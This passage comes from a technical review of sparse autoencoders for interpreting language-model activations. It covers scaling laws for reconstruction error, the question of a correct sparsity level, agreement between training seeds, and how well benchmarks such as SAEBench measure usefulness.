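The joint law's form also appears in SAEs trained without a preset k, which is evidence that it isn't specific to TopK. The evidence for its dependence on width comes from six layers, with undertrained SAEs only partly filtered out. Still, Zaher and colleagues found the regularity by measuring the L0 of trained SAEs, so finding it did not require TopK.

The link between a layer's exponent and the distances between its activation vectors is also evidence that the law does more than rename λ as k. Renaming a variable could not create this link, so the law's constants must contain information about the activations. But if penalties and fixed budgets lead to the same solutions, the constants of a formula in n and λ would contain this information too. The geometric results support the claim that reconstruction error has a lawful relation to the activations,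 but they don't show that k is the best variable for describing it.

No one can yet calculate the exponent from the geometry alone. Zaher and colleagues had to fit the intercept and slopes of their relation to one of the Gemma models. Jeong and Kim's formula for unstructured signals would give an exponent of 2k/d. With k = 50 and a dimension between 15 and 26, that is between about 4 and 7, at least ten times the exponents fitted on 2B with a floor. This mismatch is unsurprising, because the formula assumes a flat cloud and a careful search for the best columns, but no better formula has replaced it here.

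### A refit with a positive width coefficient

Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted an extended version of the law to TopK SAEs at the second layer of Gemma 2 2B. They wanted to know how well a large SAE works when a researcher keeps only its g most important latents. They left the form of the floor unchanged and made the reducible part

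exp(α + β_k log k + β_n log n + β_g log g + γ_n log k log n + γ_g log k log g).

The width coefficient β_n was +0.19 and γ_n was +0.02, so error rises with n in the formula when g is fixed. Because the increase applies only at fixed g, it doesn't necessarily contradict the joint law. A larger SAE often splits a concept across several latents, so its best 16,000 latents may cover less than a complete SAE with 16,000 latents.

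For a complete SAE, g equals n and the terms in n and g combine. With β_g = 0.08 and γ_g = −0.10, the width exponent becomes

0.08 log k − 0.27.

The Gemma exponent for dictionary width is about 0.06 at k = 64, 0.12 at k = 128 and 0.23 at k = 512. The joint law for GPT-4 gives 0.19, 0.22 and 0.28. In both cases, wider dictionaries reduce the error, and extra width helps more when k is larger. The exponents differ a good deal between the two models, although rounding in the published coefficients could shift the Gemma values by 0.05 or more.

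The SAEs had three widths, from 16,384 to 65,536, and were trained on only 50 million tokens. Gao and colleagues needed billions of tokens for SAEs of similar widths to converge, so this fit probably describes an early stage of training. Its R² was 0.978 on held-out text. But Peter and Søgaard used the same SAEs to fit the eight constants, so the R² doesn't show how well the fit would predict the error of a new SAE.

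### Transcoders

A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it predicts the output of one part of a language model from that part's input instead of reconstructing its own input. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, researchers at ByteDance trained transcoders that cover all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B-Base together, with latents that can write to every later layer.

The error, averaged over layers, fell as the width to the power −0.16 when the width rose from 8,192 to 32,768 latents per layer, with an average of 10 active latents per layer. Doubling the width therefore lowered the error by about 11%. At the largest width, the error fell as the number of active latents per layer to the power −0.13 when that number rose from 5 to 20, so doubling it lowered the error by about 9%.

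The ByteDance group describes these exponents as similar in size to those of the GPT-4 law over a comparable range. That depends on what counts as k. With k = 10, the GPT-4 law implies exponents with magnitudes of about 0.07 for width and 0.14 for k, so its width exponent is less than half the one the group measured. With k = 360, the total number of active latents over all layers, the implied magnitudes are 0.15 and 0.13, which are close to the measured ones. A transcoder has no single obvious equivalent of an SAE's k, so this agreement is a weak test of the law.

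Each sweep also covered only a fourfold range. Because each changed one variable at a time, the sweeps can't show whether width helps more at larger k, the joint law's most distinctive feature. The group fitted new exponents and did not predict results for an untried width or k.

The 2025 survey *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law* lists the relation between error, width and k among established scaling laws, but for TopK it relies on the original work by Gao and colleagues, so it adds no new evidence for the law.

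### Text embeddings and a small forecast

The TopK SAEs in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* reconstruct text embeddings, vectors that each summarise a whole text, usually for use in search. The texts were abstracts of 272,000 astrophysics papers and 153,000 computer science papers. The researchers fitted a separate power law, without a floor, for each subject and each k. For astrophysics at k = 16 it was

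L = 0.61 n^(−0.12).

In computer science, the exponent rose steadily from 0.13 at k = 16 to 0.18 at k = 128. In astrophysics, it rose from 0.12 to 0.15 at k = 64, then fell to 0.13. The increase with k that the joint law describes is therefore clear in computer science but doubtful in astrophysics.

The GPT-4 constants do not carry over to text embeddings. For k = 16 and 3,072 latents, the joint law gives an error of about 0.64, but the measured error was 0.23 in both subjects. This mismatch is expected because text embeddings are a different kind of vector from GPT-4's activations.

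The researchers used all five widths in each fit, so they made no forecast. But they published the individual errors, which makes a small test possible. A power law fitted to the four narrower widths, from 3,072 to 9,216 latents, gives the following predictions for 12,288:

| k | Astrophysics, predicted | Astrophysics, measured | Computer science, predicted | Computer science, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
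| 16 | 0.194 | 0.196 | 0.189 | 0.190 |
| 32 | 0.147 | 0.152 | 0.147 | 0.146 |
| 64 | 0.113 | 0.115 | 0.118 | 0.116 |
| 128 | 0.095 | 0.094 | 0.095 | 0.094 |

All eight predictions are within about 3% of the measured error. For computer science, they are within about 1%. The error there fell by 3% to 6% between the last two widths, so the power law did much better than assuming no change. For astrophysics, the error fell by only 1% to 4%, and the power law did little better than that assumption.

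The new width was only a third larger than the widest one in the fit, so this test is close to Lakatos's case of swan B. Three of the four astrophysics predictions were too low, as they would be if the curve had begun to flatten towards a floor. But three of the four computer science predictions were too high, and all the differences are small enough to be chance variation between training runs.

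## Whether k has a correct value

Under the joint law, error always falls as k increases. The law doesn't identify a correct k, so researchers choose one by weighing accuracy against the number of active latents they have to interpret. In *Sparse but Wrong*, David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso argue that there is a correct choice, because activations have a true L0 and an SAE trained with a different L0 learns the wrong features.

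### A toy model with known features

The argument starts from artificial data, for which the true L0 is known. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso choose a set of perpendicular feature directions, how often each feature is active, and how the features correlate. To make an activation vector, they draw the active features at random, multiply each one's direction by a strength, and add the results. The true L0 is the average number of active features per vector. They also build a "ground-truth SAE" by hand, using the feature directions as its encoder and decoder directions.

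The smallest version has five features in 20 dimensions. Each is active 40% of the time, so the true L0 is 2. One feature, f₀, is positively correlated with the other four, which are uncorrelated with one another. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 recovers all five directions.

With an L0 of 1.8, the SAE moves away from the correct solution even when training starts there. The latents for the other four features each gain a component of f₀, but not of one another. This component is negative if the feature's correlation with f₀ is negative, and absent if they are uncorrelated. Below an L0 of 1.7, the latents hardly resemble the features.

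### Why too small a k rewards mixing

Two perpendicular features are enough to show the incentive. Suppose the SAE can use only one latent per input and every active feature has strength 1. f₁ occurs alone on 40% of inputs, f₁ and f₂ occur together on another 40%, and the rest are empty. A latent along f₁ reconstructs f₁ perfectly when it is alone but misses f₂ when both are present, so the average squared error is 0.4. A latent along 0.6f₁ + 0.4f₂ has an error of 0.308 when f₁ is alone and 0.077 when both are present, for an average of 0.154.

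An SAE with a second latent can reconstruct every input exactly while using one latent at a time, if one latent lies along f₁ and the other along f₁ + f₂. The loss is therefore lower when the second latent represents the combination than when it represents f₂.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove a general version for TopK SAEs without biases, in which each latent's encoder and decoder directions are the same. If some inputs contain more than k active features, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error. Suppose latent i is active and feature j is present but left out. Adding a small amount ε of feature j's direction to latent i changes the expected error at the rate

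−2 P E[mᵢmⱼ],

where P is the probability of this situation, mᵢ and mⱼ are the strengths of the two features, and E is the average over such inputs. Strengths are positive, so a little positive mixing always helps.

The proof implies positive mixing even between uncorrelated or negatively correlated features, but in the experiments uncorrelated features didn't mix and negatively correlated features mixed negatively. The biases probably explain this mismatch. A decoder bias can supply the average amount of feature j that the SAE leaves out, so latent i only has to supply the difference from that average. The difference is positive if the features tend to occur together, negative if they tend to occur apart, and zero if they are independent.

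This explanation works for BatchTopK, where a feature's own strength mostly determines whether it passes the cut-off. TopK keeps only the k strongest features for each input, so a feature is more likely to be left out when others are active. As a result, even independent features might mix. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect their results to apply to TopK, but they tested only BatchTopK and JumpReLU.

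### When k is too large

A larger toy model has 50 features in 100 dimensions, random correlations, and a true L0 of 11. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learns the features exactly. With an L0 of 5, every latent is a mixture of features, and the latents for common features are the worst. With an L0 of 18, the SAE also mixes features, but many latents are still correct.

The cause is different when k is too large. The correct dictionary can reconstruct everything, so a wrong one can't have a lower loss, but it may have an equally low one. For example, latents along f₁ + f₂ and f₁ − f₂ add up to a multiple of f₁, so an SAE that can activate more latents than it needs can represent f₁ without a latent dedicated to it.

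An experiment with a changing L0 supports this account. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso lowered the L0 from 20 to 11 during training, the SAE ended with the correct features. When they raised it from 2 to 11, many latents were still wrong at the end. Makhzani and Frey had also lowered k during training, to avoid dead units.

The best L0 also depends on the dictionary width. An SAE with 25 latents learned its cleanest dictionary at an L0 of about 7.6, which is the average number of the 25 most common features that were active at once. Some mixing remained because the dictionary was too small. If the same holds in language models, a k that suits a narrow SAE will be too small for a wide one, and the SAEs on a fixed-k scaling curve will get further from their best L0 as width increases.

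### What this means for trade-off curves

At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE in the larger toy model had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the ground-truth SAE had 4.88. The ground-truth SAE had a higher error at every L0 below 11. A researcher who compared trade-off curves in that range would therefore reject a training method that found exactly the right features.

This problem could affect many published comparisons. Most of the evidence that TopK is better than L1, and BatchTopK better than TopK, comes from L0 values between 16 and 128. If the true L0 of those layers is higher, the better method may have a lower error partly because it mixes features better. The measured errors would still be correct, and so would a law fitted to them, but a lower error would be weaker evidence of better features.

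The meaning of the width exponent could also change. In the two-feature example, the SAE used its second latent for f₁ + f₂. A wide dictionary with a small k could do the same for thousands of common combinations. Part of the fall in error with width at k = 32 might then come from latents for combinations rather than for new features.

### Decoder similarity as a diagnostic

Since the true L0 of a language model's activations is unknown, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect measure. They take the cosine between every pair of decoder columns, ignore its sign, and average:

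c_dec = average of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all pairs i < j.

Suppose two latents detect perpendicular features, but each latent's decoder column also contains a component γ of the same third direction. The cosine between the columns rises from 0 to γ², or 0.09 for γ = 0.3. Mixing features should therefore raise c_dec. In the larger toy model, c_dec was lowest at the true L0 of 11, and this remained roughly true when the 50 features were represented in 40 dimensions.

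c_dec can't reach zero in a large dictionary. Even random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B have an average absolute cosine of about 0.017, so the useful comparison is between c_dec values at different L0.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used sparse probing to check the measure on language models. A sparse probe is a classifier that can use only a few latents to recognise a concept (16 in the layer 12 tests described below). A high score suggests that individual latents correspond to human concepts. The benchmark has more than 100 such tasks.

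They trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B and layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B. On Llama, c_dec had a clear minimum. On Gemma, it rose sharply at low L0 but was nearly flat over a long range of higher L0, which included the minimum. In both models, the elbow of the curve, just before the sharp rise, was at an L0 of about 200, where probing was also best.

The toy model predicted that the minimum, not the elbow, would mark the true L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso seem to have adopted the elbow after seeing the curves, so by Worrall's standard the elbow's agreement with the probing scores on these two layers is weaker evidence. The elbow also roughly matched the best probing scores on layer 12 of Gemma, which is better evidence. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend c_dec mainly for ruling out clearly wrong values, especially those too low.

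On layer 12, they compared BatchTopK with JumpReLU:

| | BatchTopK | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|
| L0 with the lowest c_dec | About 200 | About 250 to 300 |
| Probing at very low L0 | Poor | Poor |
| Probing at very high L0 | Falls clearly | Stays much better |

The probing F1 scores (maximum 1) mostly lie between about 0.78 and 0.84, so a poorly chosen L0 lowers F1 by a few hundredths. This effect is much smaller than one might expect from the toy model's ruined latents.

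If an L0 of 200 to 250 is right for this layer, many SAEs in use are too sparse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that most of the public SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100. Qwen-Scope's k of 50 or 100 would also look low, although the best value could differ between models.

A latent can be similar to its neighbours without being a mixture. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that latents whose decoder columns were closer to their ten nearest neighbours were more likely to reappear when training started from a different random seed. This doesn't contradict the use of c_dec, because ten neighbours have almost no effect on an average over 32,767 possible partners. Closely related concepts can reasonably have similar directions, so c_dec is only informative about a whole dictionary.

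### One threshold for different latents

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that the single threshold of a trained BatchTopK SAE can be too high for some latents and too low for others.

Their evidence comes from projecting activation vectors onto the decoder columns of the layer 12 BatchTopK SAEs. If a column mixes features, it should overlap somewhat with many unrelated activations, giving a wide spread of projections around zero. The spread was wide at L0 values of 10 and 2,000 and much narrower at 200. At 750 it was narrower still, but a large bump also appeared at high values. They think some latents had become cleaner at 750 while others had begun to mix features.

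A histogram that pools all latents can't show which improved and which got worse, so this remains a guess. JumpReLU's better results at high L0 fit the idea, since each latent can have its own threshold, and the thresholds varied more as L0 rose. However, these JumpReLU SAEs were also trained with a sparsity penalty, which BatchTopK lacks, and it affected the encoder and decoder weights as well as the thresholds. Training JumpReLU with one shared threshold would show how much the separate thresholds matter.

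### Does a language model have a true L0?

The toy model assumes a fixed list of features, each either present or absent. Real activations may contain many weak features, and the number present then depends on the threshold for counting a feature as present. Feature manifolds raise a similar difficulty because one curved feature may need several latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso restrict their claims to features that lie along single directions.

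The joint law also gives some reason to doubt that k has a correct value. In the toy model, the ground-truth SAE has no features left to add once its L0 reaches the true value. But the fitted error for GPT-4 falls smoothly as k increases, with no point where improvement stops. A bend in the curve could still be hard to see if the number of features varied a lot between tokens.

In the toy model, JumpReLU SAEs had an L0 close to 11 across a wide range of penalty coefficients λ. The earlier orthonormal example had the same property, with a wide range of λ giving two active latents, so this result does not show that λ behaves differently from k. Once an SAE has used all the strong features, another latent removes little error, so λ can fall a long way before using that latent lowers the total loss.

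A similar plateau in a language model would be good evidence for a true L0. On GPT-2 Small, Bussmann and colleagues had to divide λ by 5 to raise L0 from 16 to 64, so there is no obvious plateau in that range. There could still be one at a higher L0.

### Whether training runs agree

If the activations determined one correct dictionary and training found it, SAEs that started from different random seeds should learn the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* with two TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, a small open language model. Both SAEs had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same data in the same order. Paulo and Belrose paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other, and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between the two encoder directions and between the two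 decoder directions.

Only 42% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Even with nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in one had no counterpart in any of the others. Some of these latents were clearly interpretable, so a single run can miss interpretable features.

Agreement fell with wider dictionaries and larger k, and rose with longer training. On GPT-2, agreement was higher for SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of the features that the model truly uses.

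*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) provides a more detailed comparison on Pythia-160M, with three seeds per setting. It measures reconstruction by R² and agreement by the average cosine between matched decoder columns. Higher is better for both.

| Width | L0, approx. | R², ReLU | R², TopK | Agreement, ReLU | Agreement, TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 32 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
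| 3,072 | 64 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| 3,072 | 128 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| 6,144 | 32 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| 6,144 | 64 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 6,144 | 128 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 12,288 | 32 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 12,288 | 64 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| 12,288 | 128 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.61 |

TopK reconstructs better but has lower agreement in all nine settings. The ReLU SAEs use an L1 penalty, and their L0 is within five of TopK's except in the second row, where it is 55. BatchTopK's agreement is within 0.02 of TopK's throughout.

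Duplicate latents can inflate agreement across seeds, and the ReLU SAEs have more of them. But at a width of 6,144 and an L0 near 128, only 172 ReLU latents are duplicates. Even if all of them matched perfectly across seeds, the other latents would average more than 0.82, compared with 0.67 for TopK. Duplicates could explain the small gap at a width of 12,288 and an L0 near 32, where the ReLU SAEs have 1,369 duplicates.

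The pattern is less consistent on other models. On GPT-2 Small, ReLU had lower agreement than TopK at an L0 near 32 for the two larger widths. At the largest width, ReLU scored 0.42 and TopK scored 0.80, but about 59% of the ReLU latents were dead. Average agreement over all settings on two language models and two vision models was 0.74 for ReLU and 0.73 for TopK.

A dictionary can also have both low error and high agreement. Choi and colleagues developed a method that replaces the encoder with a separate search for the best latent values on each input. On GPT-2 Small, with a width of 6,144 and an L0 near 128, it reached an R² of 0.94 and an agreement of 0.89, while TopK reached an R² of 0.95 and an agreement of 0.72. The two methods used about the same number of latents and had similar errors, so neither L0 nor reconstruction error determines how reproducible a dictionary is.

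### What disagreement means

Two dictionaries can have different latents and still describe much the same information. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs with k = 64 on GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other SAEs had a latent with a similar decoder direction. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of them. Most latents reappeared either in nearly all of the other SAEs or in almost none.

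This 75% is not directly comparable with the 42% on Pythia, because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions and let several latents match the same latent. They also studied a different model with a narrower dictionary.

Removing unstable latents raised the reconstruction error and the language model's prediction loss much less than removing stable latents did, even when the experimenters removed four times as many unstable ones. Many unstable latents responded to fragments of words or to punctuation.

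Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable latents from different runs occupied similar regions of the activation space. They suggest that each run divides the same region into different directions, much as a plane can be described with different pairs of axes. But the region's effective dimension is about 60% of the full space, so even unrelated regions of this size would overlap substantially. The better evidence is that a classifier trained to recognise unstable latents by their decoder directions in one SAE worked almost as well on SAEs from other seeds.

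The effect of k on agreement is harder to reconcile with a true L0 of about 200. If a larger k brought the SAEs closer to the correct dictionary, agreement should rise, but in the Pythia-160M table it falls at every width as L0 rises from 32 to 128. Lim and colleagues found a steeper fall on the smaller Pythia-70m, where about 64% of latents were stable across three seeds at k = 64, 56% at k = 128, and only 3% at k = 256. At k = 256, half the dimension of that model's activation vectors, few latents were active often enough to study, but even among those only about 16% were stable.

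These models may have a lower true L0 than Gemma. Different runs may also learn the same wrong latents when k is too small. In the toy model, the correlations between features determine which mixtures lower the error, so different runs could easily learn the same mixtures. When k is too large, several dictionaries may fit equally well, so different runs can learn different dictionaries.

Agreement is therefore not a reliable sign that k is correct. Choi and colleagues found that agreement correlated strongly with the recovery of known features in artificial data (r = 0.90 for dictionaries). But those inputs had 60 active features on average and the TopK SAEs used k = 60, so the correlation might not hold for a k that is much too small.

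### Consequences for the reparametrization reading

The results on Pythia-160M are further evidence that setting k and setting an L1 coefficient produce different solutions. At similar L0, TopK and ReLU SAEs differ in reconstruction error and in how much the dictionary depends on the random seed. However, agreement between seeds of the same method doesn't show how much the two methods' features differ. A direct test would match ReLU latents with TopK latents and compare their agreement with the agreement between seeds of the same method.

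BatchTopK and JumpReLU behaved alike on Gemma at low L0, as expected if setting an L0 penalty is nearly interchangeable with setting an average k. They differed at high L0, possibly because JumpReLU has a separate threshold for each latent or because of how its penalty trains the other weights. Neither explanation depends on whether the researcher sets k or λ.

A correct L0 would be a fact about the activations that is missing from the joint law. It would also be the same whether a researcher set k directly or searched for the right λ. The claim that one exists can be tested on a new layer. The elbow in decoder similarity, the best probing score and any plateau in JumpReLU's L0 should all occur at about the same value, and that value should rise as the dictionary gets wider.

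## Whether lower reconstruction error brings better results in use

Gao and colleagues wanted features that are useful in applications, not just a better trade-off between sparsity and error. A k = 1 dictionary of unlimited width would reconstruct perfectly without providing any useful features, so they also judged their SAEs by four other measures.

Their results and those of later studies concern two separate questions. The first is whether TopK SAEs do better than L1 SAEs on a task. The second is whether the error that the joint law predicts for a given n and k also predicts performance on that task. TopK could beat L1 on every task even if widening a TopK dictionary did not improve performance on any of them.

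### The four measures of 2024

The first measure is downstream loss, the language model's prediction loss when reconstructions replace its activations. When L0 was fixed and the width varied, the increase in this loss closely followed a power law in reconstruction error. Reconstruction error is thus a good guide to how much an SAE of a given design and L0 harms the model's predictions. If the error levels off at a floor, the harm should too. The harm was still considerable for the 16-million-latent SAE, as the earlier comparison with 10% of GPT-4's compute showed.

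The second measure uses 61 classification tasks, on concepts such as sentiment or the language of a text. For each task, Gao and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to each latent's score and kept the result of the best latent. A good result means at least one latent tracks the concept. The measure assumes that a good SAE has latents for these particular concepts, and Gao and colleagues describe it as quite noisy.

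The third measure is whether a short pattern of tokens can explain when a latent is active. A program called Neuron to Graph (N2G) takes passages that activate the latent, cuts each one down to the shortest ending that still activates it, and checks which of the remaining tokens matter. The resulting pattern is scored on recall, the share of the latent's activations that it matches, and precision, the share of its matches on which the latent is active. Recall alone can mislead. If a latent is active only at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", the pattern "stop" matches every activation but also matches many passages where the latent is inactive.

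The last measure is how narrowly a latent affects the model's output. Gao and colleagues set one latent to zero and recorded the change in the score of every vocabulary token, at that position and later ones. They computed an effective fraction of scores affected, which is 100% if all the scores change equally and close to 0% if only a few change. This fraction was 10–14% for latents in their GPT-2 Small SAEs and about 60% for single entries of the residual stream.

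| Measure | Wider dictionary | Larger k |
|---|---|---|
| Downstream loss | Better | Better |
| Best latent on 61 tasks | Generally better | Better at first, then worse |
| Explanations by token patterns | Generally better | Worse |
| Narrow effects on the output | Generally better | Better, but worse at k = 512 |

Wider autoencoders generally did better on all four measures, but the effect of k depended on the measure. At k = 512, where many latents are dense, classification results got worse and effects became less narrow. The joint law does not predict either change.

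### TopK against L1

Lower reconstruction error explains only part of TopK's advantage over L1 in downstream loss. On GPT-2 Small, at an L0 of 128, TopK SAEs had lower downstream loss than L1 SAEs even at the same normalised MSE, so the L1 SAEs' remaining error does more harm to the model's predictions.

TopK also generally did better on the 61 classification tasks. On token patterns, its recall was more than 1.5 times that of L1 SAEs of the same width and similar L0, while its precision was at least 0.9 times theirs. Gao and colleagues attribute the gain to TopK zeroing small activations, many of which don't fit the pattern.

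These results favour TopK, but they come from the group that proposed it for language models. Bal made an independent comparison on the toy network described earlier, which represents 22 of its 32 features well. Bal counted a feature as recovered if the absolute cosine similarity between its direction and at least one latent's decoder column was 0.90 or higher.

| Method | L0 | Squared error | Features recovered |
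|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 4.0 | 0.0106 | 100% |
| L1 | 4.4 | 0.0143 | 77% |
| TopK | 9.0 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| L1 | 7.9 | 0.0052 | 27% |
| TopK | 12.9 | 0.0003 | 11% |
| L1 | 14.7 | 0.0031 | 15% |

At an L0 of about 4, TopK had lower error than L1 and recovered more features. At an L0 of 13 to 15, its error was about a tenth of L1's, but it recovered no more features. Within each method, recovery fell as the error fell. The larger L0 values exceed the network's 8 dimensions, so an autoencoder can easily reach low error there without finding the features.

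The figures for large k also seem unstable. When Bal retrained the k = 13 SAE with stricter control of the arithmetic, it recovered 18 of the 22 features, or 82%, whereas three earlier runs had averaged 11%. Bal attributes the change to training converging to different weights. Because runs at the same k can differ this much, the decline in recovery is weak evidence about the effect of k.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with low error in a larger test of four SAE designs on artificial data with known features. Three of the designs recovered only 7–9% of the features while explaining around 71% of the variance, which corresponds to a normalised MSE of about 0.29. The joint law predicts a similar error for a GPT-4 SAE with a million latents and k = 128. The two datasets are very different, but the test shows that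 an SAE can have an error of this size and still miss most of the features.

### Directions that match but never activate

A latent may fail to detect a feature even when their directions match. Bal presented one feature at a time to the toy network, set the matched latent to zero, and measured how much of the feature disappeared from the network's output.

After the retraining, the k = 4 SAE recovered all 22 features, but two of the matched latents never activated when their feature was present. The same happened for 3 of the 18 features that the k = 13 SAE recovered. Lower error had not solved this problem, and the two latents that failed at k = 4 had cosines above 0.999.

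At k = 4, this happened because the toy network had stored some features in pairs with opposite directions. The SAE learned one latent for each pair, with a positive score for one feature and a negative score for the other. The encoder sets negative scores to zero, so the latent was active for only one of the two features. The cosine test ignores sign, so it counted both as recovered.

These latents could still be used to change the network's output. Setting one to a negative value produced the missing feature with little effect on the other features. A latent can therefore be useless for detecting a feature but good for steering a model towards it.

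Bal also used 83 concepts to audit a published SAE for GPT-2 Small. Only 7 of the concepts had a matching latent, and one of those latents never activated for its concept. The toy result may also apply to real models, but one case out of seven is far too few to estimate how often it does.

### Lower error from a different design

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) compared more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, including L1, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU. They trained the SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M at three widths from about 4,000 to 65,000, with L0 from 20 to 1,000. Many of the scores depend strongly on L0, so they advise comparing designs over a range of L0 values.

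SAEBench has eight measures. Three have come up already: loss recovered, automated explanations and sparse probing. The other five examine particular concepts:

- Feature absorption measures how often a general latent fails because a more specific one has taken over part of its job.
- RAVEL tests whether changing latents can alter one fact without altering related ones. For example, the model should place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French.
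- Unlearning tests whether suppressing latents can remove the model's knowledge of biology without harming its other knowledge.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned to use gender to predict profession, and tests whether removing gender latents corrects it.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the latents for one class and checks that only the classifier for that class gets worse.

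Matryoshka SAEs, which here combine nested dictionaries with the BatchTopK rule, gave the clearest result. They reconstructed slightly worse than other designs but did best on five of the eight measures (absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP), especially at an L0 between 40 and 200. Their advantage in separating concepts grew with width.

Absorption helps explain how an SAE with higher reconstruction error can have better latents. Suppose a dictionary has latents for "mammal" and "pig". Both should be active on a pig, but if the pig latent's decoder column includes the mammal direction, the SAE can leave the mammal latent off. With a fixed k, another latent can be active in its place, which lowers the error. A researcher who relies on the mammal latent to find mammals will then miss pigs. Training nested dictionaries discourages absorption because the smaller dictionaries need general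 latents that work without the specific ones.

At the same width and L0, the SAE with lower reconstruction error can be worse at detecting concepts. The joint law describes one design at a time, so this doesn't contradict it. But it does mean that a new design with a lower trade-off curve won't necessarily detect concepts better.

### How reliable the benchmark scores are

Some of SAEBench's scores are doubtful. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran six of the benchmark's tests five times each on the same JumpReLU SAE, changing only the random seed. The spread of the scores shows how much two single runs must differ before the difference is unlikely to be noise.

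| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated explanations | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

SCR and TPP also failed more basic checks. With 500 latents removed, both scores fell as training went on, which would mean that training made the SAEs worse. SCR fell on both BatchTopK SAEs even with the recommended 10 latents removed. Chanin concludes that nobody should use either test to evaluate SAEs. Two of the five measures on which Matryoshka SAEs did best are therefore weak evidence for them, which leaves absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing.

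Small differences between SAEs were hard to detect with most tests. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each, and the differences between variants clearly exceeded the noise on only 7 of 34 scores. Four of the seven were reconstruction measures. The other three were the RAVEL combined score and the scores for probing on 113 datasets with one latent and with five.

This helps explain why researchers keep using reconstruction error, which changes smoothly during training and separates similar SAEs better than any other score in the audit. But as Chanin points out, a precise metric can still measure the wrong thing. The noise also weakens some negative results, since a study that finds no link between error and usefulness may have used a test too noisy to show one.

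### Lower error from a wider dictionary

The joint law most directly concerns width, so the most relevant studies add latents while keeping the design fixed. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) did this with BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using the more reliable probing and RAVEL tests.

When the width rose 32-fold, from 16,384 to 524,288 latents, the accuracy of single-latent probing rose by only about 0.006 for each design. The joint law predicts that reconstruction error for GPT-4 at k = 50 would fall by 28% over the same range. The gain in accuracy is probably real, since it is slightly above Chanin's threshold and is an average over five seeds.

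The SAEs trained on only 50 million tokens, far too few for convergence at these widths, so their error may not have fallen nearly as much as the law predicts. Longer training might have revealed a larger benefit. However, Google's JumpReLU SAE of the same width, which trained for much longer, scored about the same:

| SAE with 524,288 latents | Training tokens | Single-latent probing | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
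| BatchTopK | 50 million | below 0.774 | 0.748 |
| Matryoshka | 50 million | 0.774 | below 0.748 |
| JumpReLU (Gemma Scope) | 8 billion | 0.774 | 0.756 |
| BeFOND | 50 million | 0.789 | 0.827 |

Vafaii and colleagues propose BeFOND, which has no encoder and instead revises its latent values several times for each input, so that latents with overlapping directions compete to explain the input. Its probing accuracy rose from 0.771 to 0.789 and its RAVEL score from 0.786 to 0.827 over the same range of widths. Wider dictionaries could therefore still score higher on these tests, and the small gains of the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs reflect how those SAEs used their extra latents. The table doesn't show whether BatchTopK or JumpReLU is better, because the two SAEs also differed in training data and preprocessing.

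### A test with human labels

Human-labelled images allow a different kind of check. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) trained TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU SAEs on two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, with widths from 128 to 4,096 latents and k = 32 for every design except JumpReLU. The images came from CUB, a collection of birds with 312 labelled attributes, and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with 80 kinds of labelled object.

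Klotz and colleagues gave each SAE two scores, one of which measures how well the activity of up to three latents matches each human label. This matching score rises with width even in an untrained SAE, because more latents produce more chance matches, so they subtracted the untrained SAE's score. Chance may also explain part of the improvement with width on the 61 tasks that Gao and colleagues used in 2024, because they also kept the best of all the latents.

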